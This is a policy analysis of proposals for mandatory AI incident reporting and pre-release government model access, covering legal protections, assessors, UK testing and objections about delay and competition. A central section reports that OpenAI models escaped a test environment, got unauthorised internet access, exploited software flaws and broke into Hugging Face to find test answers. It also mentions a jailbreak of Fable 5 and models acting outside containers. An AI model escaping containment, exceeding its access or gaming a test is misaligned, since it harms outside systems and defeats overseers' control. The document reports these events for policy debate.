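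The government also has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. Under the White House's 2017 charter, agencies submit previously unknown flaws to a board that includes the intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. Its members weigh how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The charter favours telling the software's maker unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret.

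This process is the best answer to the conflict of interest, but it has gaps. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, the deliberations are mostly secret, and the charter allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with outside partners. The board would also struggle to review large numbers of flaws. Spending ten minutes on each of the 271 that Mythos found in Firefox would take 45 hours. The process also concerns flaws in software, so it gives no guidance on when to tell anyone that a model has become good at finding them.

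Congress could close most of these gaps through the terms it sets for access. The NSA would have to report any flaw it found with an unreleased model to the software's maker within a few days, unless the board voted to keep the flaw secret. The agency would then tell Congress how many flaws it had found and how many it had kept secret. It would lose some opportunities to spy, but developers would have less reason to fear that they were supplying a weapon.

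### What officials could do with a report under the AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Moran's bill would protect developers who report a dangerous capability or an incident to the commerce secretary. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the main protections are:

- *Public records.* The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to a report, and nobody could obtain it under state or local records laws.
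- *Lawsuits.* Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or demand it in the course of a case. The same goes for material that the developer created solely to prepare the report.
- *Regulation.* Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.
- *Trade secrets and privilege.* A developer would not lose legal protection for confidential material by including it in a report.

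The bill has three exceptions to the limits on lawsuits and regulation. Any agency may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The commerce secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty. A developer also remains liable for its conduct if someone can prove the case with independently obtained information.

The third exception stops a company from avoiding blame by reporting its own failure. Suppose a company ignores its engineers' warning, its model shuts down a hospital's computers, and the company then files a full report. The hospital could not use the report in court, but it could still demand the engineers' original emails and test logs, because the company did not create them solely for the report.

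The protections also cover only what the developer submits. Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's researchers, so the bill would not have stopped the government from using that information. This limit gives developers a reason to report before someone else does.

### Whether a regulator barred from regulating can still act

If a developer reported that its unreleased model could take control of software used in power stations, the commerce secretary could share the report with the NSA and CISA, warn power companies and help them repair their systems. The exception for security risks clearly allows all of this. The secretary could also ask the developer to delay the model's release, but the developer could refuse.

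A fine would be much harder to impose. A state regulator that thought the developer had been careless could not base a case on the report and would have to find its own evidence, perhaps from a former employee or a customer. The bill doesn't settle whether evidence counts as independent if officials looked for it only because of the report, so a court might have to decide.

It is least clear whether the secretary could use a report to stop a release. The bill doesn't grant that power, so the secretary would need another law, such as the export controls used against Anthropic in June. The bill forbids regulation based on a report, and the developer would argue that requiring a licence is regulation. The government would reply that it was preventing a risk to national security, and it has the better argument because the bill's exceptions override the ban. All three capability triggers require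 a possible serious risk to national security or public safety, so the exception could apply to almost any report of a dangerous capability.

The bill protects developers well against punishment for past conduct but poorly against restrictions on what they do next. That seems about right for a dangerous capability, since officials who know of an imminent threat should not have to ignore it. But a company that read only the ban on regulation might expect more protection than it would get. If Congress later lets the secretary block releases, it should specify whether a report can be used to justify a block.

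The ban could also stop officials from applying what they learn from reports. After a year, the secretary might notice that five developers had missed the same capability because they tested with too little computing power. A new rule requiring better tests would regulate all five, partly on the basis of what they had submitted. The security exception might allow this, but the bill would be better if it expressly let officials use combined information from several reports to write general rules.

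The bill would also let the secretary check a report by subpoenaing records and testimony and by ordering a developer to produce material it left out. These powers could be used only to enforce the reporting duty, so the secretary could demand test logs to find out whether a report was complete, but not to study the model.

### Storing the secrets and publishing the findings

If one agency held every developer's reports, a single breach could expose them all. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The bill would give the secretary 180 days to set up procedures for protecting the information, but it would also allow sharing with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would have to follow the same limits on use.

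Even a very secretive agency can lose its secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals and foreign governments soon used one that exploited a flaw in Windows, including in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it.

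The risk of theft from the agency is a reason to store less information rather than abandon reporting. Developers already hold the same secrets, and officials worry about theft from them too. An agency needs to know that a model can break a certain kind of encryption, but it rarely needs a copy of the working method. Cleared officials could read the most sensitive files at the developer's offices, and the agency could store its reports on computers with no connection to the internet.

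Secrecy also has drawbacks. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) acknowledged the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together, but argued that open findings help other researchers. CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, had shown businesses which security weaknesses to avoid. Budd's modest request suggests that concern about the limits on CAISI extends beyond the administration's opponents.

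Moran's bill would allow public summaries but not require them. The exemption from public records law only stops outsiders from demanding a report, so the secretary could still publish a safe account of it. Congress could require a public summary twice a year, giving the number of reports from each developer, the kinds of capability involved and how long the government took to respond. This would let outsiders see how quickly officials acted without helping anyone build a weapon. The secretary could withhold details of a particular capability until defenders had made their repairs.

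### Assessors from federally funded research centres

The NSA helps build the classified test for covered models and also decides which models meet it, so a developer could find it hard to challenge a mistake. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called the test "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private organisations, often run by universities or nonprofits, that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names four candidates: the security centre run by MITRE, the computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already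 have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

An extra assessor could catch errors before they affected a company. Unlike private auditors whom the developers pay, the centres would be independent of the developers, because their contracts restrict outside work and they would not need the companies' money. But the Defense Department would choose the centres, and they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. They may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is wrong because they depend on the Pentagon for their budgets.

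A different sponsor could reduce this problem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that Commerce sponsor a new research centre. The centre could give CAISI more staff and flexibility, but would take time to build. Existing centres could start sooner. The four named centres were chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so the government could add others with laboratory expertise for biology. Either way, the assessors would have to work during the 30-day access period to avoid lengthening the wait.

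### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the more practical reason that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The request fits the June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes that order as creating an exclusive preview for the US government.

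A government can reasonably want to protect its own networks first, but British testers were unlikely to attack American hospitals, and their findings had often helped American companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their security after joint work by CAISI and UK AISI, according to NIST (2025). This year, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, as Transformer points out. This shows that the companies were getting useful results from the British, though CAISI's tests were not necessarily worse, since it may have reported its findings privately.

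The dispute interrupted that work. Kelly reported on September 25 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. About two weeks later the administration reversed its position, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without defying the White House. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) called this a big win for Britain.

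The reversal allows British access again but does not guarantee it, and a new request could end it. Having the two governments test one after the other would also waste time. If each needed three weeks, a developer would have to wait six weeks for both sets of results or release the model before the British had finished. If they tested at the same time and shared their findings, both could finish in three weeks, and CAISI would have the help of an institute with several times its budget.

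## Why supporters say voluntary disclosure is not enough

The dispute over British testing showed how easily early access can end, and US agencies' own access rests on the companies' consent. Supporters of a federal reporting window want a law under which officials get the information either way. Their case has five premises:

1. Developers learn of a dangerous capability before anyone else does.
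2. The government can use early knowledge in ways that developers cannot.
3. Voluntary disclosure will fail when it matters.
4. The costs of a legal duty are acceptable.
5. The law permits it.

The costs and legality of a reporting window matter only if the window would achieve something. A warning is useless if officials can't act on it, and a law adds little if companies would always warn them anyway.

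### Who makes the case

Supporters seldom spell out the whole argument, and they disagree about how far to take it. Representative Moran's June bill, which would require reports within seven days, reflects a fairly narrow version. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said that "the government needs a reliable window into powerful AI models" and that the bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate. On this view, officials need information more than control. But a month later Moran also co-sponsored Representative Lieu's shutdown bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

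Senator Warner puts more weight on consistency. In an August 4 letter described by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), Warner and other senators argued that case-by-case regulation would not deal with the risks, and that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". They also warned that unpredictable treatment of American models could drive customers to foreign ones, including Chinese models. This argument for a mandate is unusual because opponents normally cite Chinese competition as a reason against one.

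Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) holds the broadest version of this view. On September 16 it joined 19 other organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, in writing to the Senate that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and argued that transparency without binding standards would keep falling short. A reporting window would give them only part of what they asked for.

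### Developers have the evidence first

Only the developer can watch a model during training and internal use, so the developer usually has the first evidence of a new capability. According to OpenAI (2026), the model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A pre-release access period would never have applied to that model. The December cryptography findings also came from unreleased models.

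The Hugging Face case, however, counts against the premise that developers learn of problems first. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI told anyone that its own models were responsible. In June, researchers at Amazon rather than Anthropic found the prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. If outsiders sometimes learn first, a reporting duty that covers only developers will miss some problems.

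Supporters can reply that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI held the records that could show this, and its staff had seen related warning signs since May. Developers seem to have the evidence first, without necessarily knowing what it means. This affects how Congress should write the law, because a duty to report what a company "knows, or reasonably believes" may do nothing when an engineer dismisses an alert as unimportant. Officials would also need a way to check how companies handle alerts.

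Developers would also need to hear from outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a coordinated disclosure system in 2024 in which anyone who discovers a dangerous capability counts as a "finder", and developers would set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers.

### What officials can do with a warning

O'Brien and colleagues also give the fullest account of why early knowledge is useful. The government coordinator they propose would pass important reports to working groups of agencies, each with a lead agency, to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. Defenders need this time because they have to repair every system, and an attacker has to find only one that is still unrepaired.

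The head start lasts only until other developers catch up. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the slow end, and under 2 × 10^24 at the fast end, an amount many small companies could afford. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

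*Patching.* The maker of a faulty program has to reproduce the flaw, write a repair and test it. Each operator then has to install it, which for a hospital may mean taking a system offline for a night. Officials can help decide which repairs come first and keep several companies from working on the same flaw. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, exists partly to do this, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

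A warning can help infrastructure operators before anyone knows which flaws a model will find. If a water company learns that a new model can break into industrial control systems, it can disconnect equipment that doesn't need the internet, change old passwords, test its backups and put more staff on call. CISA can reach many operators that have no relationship with an AI developer, and some would take its warning more seriously than one from a company that sells security tools.

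Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens. A developer might find that its model can disguise a dangerous sequence so that screening software no longer recognises it. Officials who knew of this could privately warn the DNA companies, which could update their software before the model's release. If the developer instead published the result, the companies and any would-be attacker would learn of it on the same day.

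### Where a warning helps little

Other biological defences take much longer. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that someone improves a freely available biological design tool until it gives real help in designing pathogens, while the government tracks the tool's progress and gradually develops countermeasures. A new vaccine can take many months even in an emergency, so a few weeks' notice of a model's release would make little difference to developing one.

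A warning about one flaw is also of limited use when a model can find others. On July 6, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a vulnerability that OpenAI's models had exploited during tests. Two days later, the models began using a different vulnerability in the same product to reach the internet. JFrog's other customers would have benefited more from a warning that a model had become very good at finding such flaws than from a fix for any one flaw.

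Some harm may already have happened by the time the warning arrives. If a weakness in encryption lets someone read protected messages, changing the encryption protects only future messages, and a spy who copied the old ones can still read them.

A sceptic could accept that warnings help but question what the government adds. Developers already report flaws to software makers, and Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview without a law requiring it. Official warnings can also cause confusion. On December 2, the NSA called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, and the same day joined two other federal offices in announcing that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

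The same episode shows what officials can contribute. Two competing companies had separately found weaknesses. A company that knows only its own discovery might think it is years ahead, but an agency with both reports can see that capable rivals, including foreign ones, may soon make similar discoveries. The NSA could also compare the findings with what it knows about foreign spies. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed its call.

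Early knowledge seems most valuable to the government when a fix exists but thousands of organisations have to make it. Encryption is a good example. The new standards were ready, but even Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to finish adopting them several years from now. They have since moved the date to the first half of 2027.

### What a developer gains and loses by telling

A developer has good reasons to tell the government about a dangerous capability. Officials may help it warn the right people, and openness builds trust that the company may need later. Disclosure can even be good advertising. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI showed caution, but it also let customers know how strong the model was.

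Developers have the strongest reasons to stay silent near a launch or a sale of shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies hoped to go public soon, possibly in record-breaking offerings, and so had to reassure investors about growth and governments about risk. A worrying report could unsettle investors, lead to lawsuits or delay a product. Every other developer could see that Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks in June after officials learned of a jailbreak.

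A company will tend to disclose a capability that makes its model look powerful and its safeguards look sound. It has less reason to volunteer that it lost control of a model, ignored a warning or broke its own rules.

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023* adds that the company reportedly didn't inform the FBI either, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but they made this national security judgement without the intelligence that could have confirmed it.

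### Who told whom in July 2026

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment while the company was measuring how well they could hack with some safeguards switched off. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives most of the dates. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced the attack.

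| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Models get unauthorised internet access, and around the same time an OpenAI team notices |
| June 27 | A security alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised server offline and tells JFrog about a flaw |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face's production systems |
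| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Reuters' sources gave a different date for OpenAI's discovery. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays two people's claim that OpenAI realised this on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. On either account, Hugging Face had contacted federal investigators before OpenAI contacted it about the attack.

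It is unclear whether or when OpenAI itself told a federal agency. Its description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog and outside advisers but no agency. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any part of the government, and complained on September 2 that its reply named nobody (Casar, 2026). OpenAI may have told officials privately, since the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The company was also seeking the government's approval for a new release that month, so the two sides were presumably talking.

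Congress mostly had to ask for information. On August 3, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). Van Hollen would not have needed to make that request if the agencies already had a right to the information.

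OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a long account of its own mistakes, with more detail than either House bill would have required in a first report, and for letting two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. But Casar objected that these investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not look into the first escape in May. Casar also wrote to Anthropic about its own incidents. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Anthropic did not address how often its models had acted outside their containers in the past year, or whether it had disclosed any such events to a government body.

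Whether a legal deadline would have brought an earlier warning depends on when the countdown started. The table uses the deadlines in the two House bills, 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act and seven days in Moran's.

| Start of the deadline | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 4 |
| Second alert, July 5 | July 8 | July 12 |
| Link to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | July 27 |

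If the deadline had started on July 20, OpenAI would have met it under both versions, because it told the public the next day. If it had started on July 5, when staff found that models had taken over an internal server, a 72-hour report would have reached officials three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers could dispute whether that discovery would have triggered either bill's reporting requirement. Moran's bill would not have applied unless Commerce had already designated the prototype.

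Even with an early report, officials would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed. So the July case supports the claim that voluntary disclosure can fail, but the failure seems to have come more from poor judgement than from concealment. A reporting duty would help prevent such misjudgements mainly if it made companies investigate alerts more seriously, for example because a regulator could later ask why they had not reported one.

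### The December disclosure

The cryptography findings are the best evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before the public and, according to their joint statement of December 5, consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, though no law required any of these steps. The NSA could therefore urge a faster change of encryption three days before the companies publicly confirmed what they had found.

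Anthropic had already shown some care in deciding which findings to publish. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication let other cryptographers learn from the work without putting anyone at immediate risk. When later findings did affect cryptography that people rely on, the company went to the government first.

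The December disclosures are a serious problem for the claim that voluntary disclosure will fail when it matters, because the findings were important. Supporters can answer that the companies had unusually good reasons to be open. Others had chosen the mathematics that contained the weaknesses, so nobody could blame Anthropic or OpenAI for them, and both companies also depend on that cryptography. In July, by contrast, the bad news was about OpenAI's own conduct.

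The government's powers may also have encouraged the companies to disclose. By December, Commerce had taken Anthropic's models off the market once, and the Super Intelligence Force had told companies to report incidents. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, responded to the joint statement by saying that the companies had committed in the "White House Accord" to act responsibly. He apparently meant the September accord, whose published terms do not require reports to agencies. A disclosure made under this much pressure is weaker evidence of what companies would do if officials were paying less attention.

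The NSA may also have asked the companies that cooperated to pause their cryptography research. News reports of this request remain disputed, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had made one. If it did, the next company with a similar discovery would have a reason to finish its research before telling anyone, a choice that a reporting deadline would take away.

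Two cases can't show how often voluntary disclosure works, and the public record is biased toward findings that companies choose to disclose and failures that victims or journalists expose. If a company finds a dangerous capability and keeps quiet, outsiders may never learn of it. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public only in July 2024. The available evidence supports the claim that voluntary disclosure is unreliable when a finding embarrasses the company or threatens a product, which is a weaker claim than supporters' strongest rhetoric requires. Even the weaker claim is a good reason to require reporting, since officials can't tell in advance which findings will be embarrassing.

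### A better voluntary system

Congress could make voluntary reporting safer and easier, so people can oppose a reporting duty without defending the present arrangements. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national hub, probably at NIST, where companies, researchers and the public could report accidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. Anyone filing a report could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those who let the hub share a redacted version would see more of what others had reported. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

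Supporters model their proposal on aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots can admit mistakes without going straight to the regulator. NIST could play a similar role for AI because it sets standards and does not punish companies. An engineer might tell NIST about a half-understood test result weeks before a company's lawyers would approve a formal report.

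The administration also prefers flexibility. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in August that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours of taking effect, as CIO Dive (2026) reported. He wanted an adaptable structure for sharing information instead. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or scores into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty to tell officials about a serious discovery within a week, because that duty would still make sense after the tests had changed.

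A hub would probably get more and franker reports than today's arrangements do. But a company with a strong reason to stay silent could still do so, and supporters worry about this most. In aviation, aircraft operators must notify federal investigators immediately of an accident, while the confidential system collects voluntary reports of errors and near misses that no law would bring to light. Congress could similarly require developers to report any serious capability they find, and set up a confidential hub for reports from employees and outside researchers and for results that nobody yet understands.

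## Objections about delay, competition and legal power

A mandatory reporting window could be too burdensome or exceed the government's powers, even if early warnings are useful and voluntary disclosure is unreliable. Two influential critics are David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Sacks helped stop the May draft of Trump's executive order, and Cruz blocked Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill in September.

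### What Sacks and Cruz object to

Sacks worries most about speed. In June he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that in August Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", while China would accept no such limits.

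A queue is a serious risk if release requires approval. If developers submitted 28 models a year and an agency could approve only 20, the backlog would grow by eight a year. A fixed access period avoids this problem because it ends on schedule whether or not the agency has finished.

Sacks has also accepted a 30-day period, at least a voluntary one. He called the cut from 90 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). He understands the order to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). But the order makes 30 days the maximum, and a law would probably make it the minimum. Sacks had also reportedly told Trump that even voluntary vetting could become de facto licensing (Fortune's *Tech billionaires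 convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026)).

Trump's former AI czar would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that the former czar told the two companies to slow down on their own if they wished, without an approval process or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". A reporting window needs no such waiver, because each developer would deal with an agency rather than with its competitors.

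Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. Nobody had an obvious reason to sue over the cryptography findings, although the government urgently needed to know about them. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from writing down a bad result. The European Union uses both liability and regulation. It will apply strict liability to software from December 9, and its AI Act separately imposes duties on developers.

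Cruz is more concerned with who holds power. When he blocked Warner's bill, he said it gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". An older Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, gives his view that broad AI regulation protects large incumbents and drives innovation to China.

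Cruz is open to some legislation and is working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. His objection to Warner's bill is strongest against the board's power to set enforceable standards, and weaker against a duty to inform an agency that cannot block anything. Even with such a duty, a developer should be able to ask a judge to review a fine or an excessive demand for records.

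### A report need not delay a release

A developer can send a report while its engineers carry on working. A first notice that took three people a week, at $200 an hour each, would cost about $24,000. A full report would cost more, but most of its contents would come from tests that a careful company runs anyway.

The larger burden comes from what officials do after they receive the information, as Anthropic found in June. The same burden arises when developers share information voluntarily, and judicial review could limit it.

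### How many days access adds

Government access can delay a release, and the length of the delay depends mostly on when the agency starts testing. If officials receive the model only when the company is ready to launch, a 30-day access period delays the release by 30 days. If the agency and the company start testing at the same time, the delay is 30 days minus the time the company needs for its own tests, or zero if the company needs 30 days or more.

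| Time the company needs for its own tests | Delay if the agency starts afterwards | Delay if both start together |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 14 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| 21 days | 30 days | 9 days |
| 42 days | 30 days | None |

The last row matches Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for 42 days before the company announced its partner programme. An agency could also begin its review with an earlier checkpoint. Each day of head start would shorten the delay by a day, unless the final version needed a full new review. The administration's framework reportedly discourages early checkpoints, which pushes companies towards the longer delays in the middle column.

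A 30-day delay can be expensive. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. If a new model would raise that rate by a tenth, the delay would cost the company about $530 million in sales. Customers, including those who wanted to use the model to repair their own software, would lose a month's use of a better model.

Companies do accept delays of this size when they see a reason. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Both interruptions affected development itself, which probably sets a company back more in a technological race than a later launch does.

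Investors seem to mind unpredictable delays especially. During the dispute over GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government-controlled releases "hugely bearish". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear rules but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". By then, executives had begun asking for a formal framework because they found the improvised one worse (The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026)). A fixed 30-day window would at least let them plan.

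### A month compared with the Chinese gap

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If the agency began testing only after the company finished and added the full 30 days, the delay would equal about a seventh of the average lead, or a quarter of the shortest. If it tested alongside a company that needed three weeks anyway, the delay would be nine days, or about 4% of the average lead.

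Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a 30-day delay equals a little over one point of progress, compared with a difference of about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The delay would not add up from one model to the next. If every release came 30 days late, the interval between releases would stay the same. The delay would add up only if a company needed the income or user feedback from one model before it could build the next.

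Sacks's argument is much stronger against Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would recur with each generation, so a company that produced one every six months could be held up for a total of 240 to 360 days over two years, more than the average gap with China. The actual delay to its research would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models, but it could still matter.

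Other estimates put China closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as having "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026)). In June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models on cyber tasks. In Moonshot AI's own results for Kimi K3, released in July, the Chinese model beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 on 19 (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and CAISI and UK AISI still placed Kimi K3 behind the best closed US models on cyber capability.

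If the gap between American and Chinese models is close to zero, a month's delay could leave American customers with a weaker model than their Chinese competitors have. But the developer's own staff and the agencies testing the new model could use it throughout the month, so the delay would affect the market more than the country's research or defence. If the longer estimates of the gap are right, the commercial harm also looks modest. When a company releases a model every three months, its customers would be using a model up to four months old during the delay, and the average Chinese rival would still be behind that model.

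### Do foreign and open-weight models escape?

A US law would mostly fail to reach Chinese developers. They could release a dangerous model while an American company waited out its 30 days, and criminals could use the Chinese model. Customers might also switch to Chinese models. Axios reported a surge in the use of open Chinese models in June, though it linked this to companies' efforts to cut costs.

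American reports would still help against foreign models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. If a closed American model can break into industrial control systems, an open one may therefore be able to do the same a few months later. Officials who learned of the capability within a week would have most of that time to warn water and power companies. The estimate covers general ability, so the lag for a particular skill could be shorter, and if there were no lag, the reports would not provide this advance warning.

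China also regulates its own developers. Kahn points out that some of its rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. Since 2023, China has required security assessments and official filings for many AI services offered to its public. Chinese companies therefore face delays of their own, but these reviews are largely about political content, so they aren't evidence that anybody tests the models for cyber or biological dangers.

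OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned officials about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. An access period would treat open and closed developers alike, since either could hand over a model 30 days before release. But a developer that has published its weights could not meet a duty to monitor or withdraw the model afterwards. If such duties drove American companies out of open-weight development, customers who wanted open models would have mostly Chinese ones to choose from. Congress can avoid this by imposing the same duties on all developers before release and requiring afterwards only what each developer is able to do.

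### Do large companies gain?

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. In his latest version of the argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he calls the requirements in Amodei's November plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says they would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses build for themselves.

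The arithmetic supports him. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year for lawyers, testers and secure computers. That is about 0.003% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the security teams and government relationships that a complex certification process would require.

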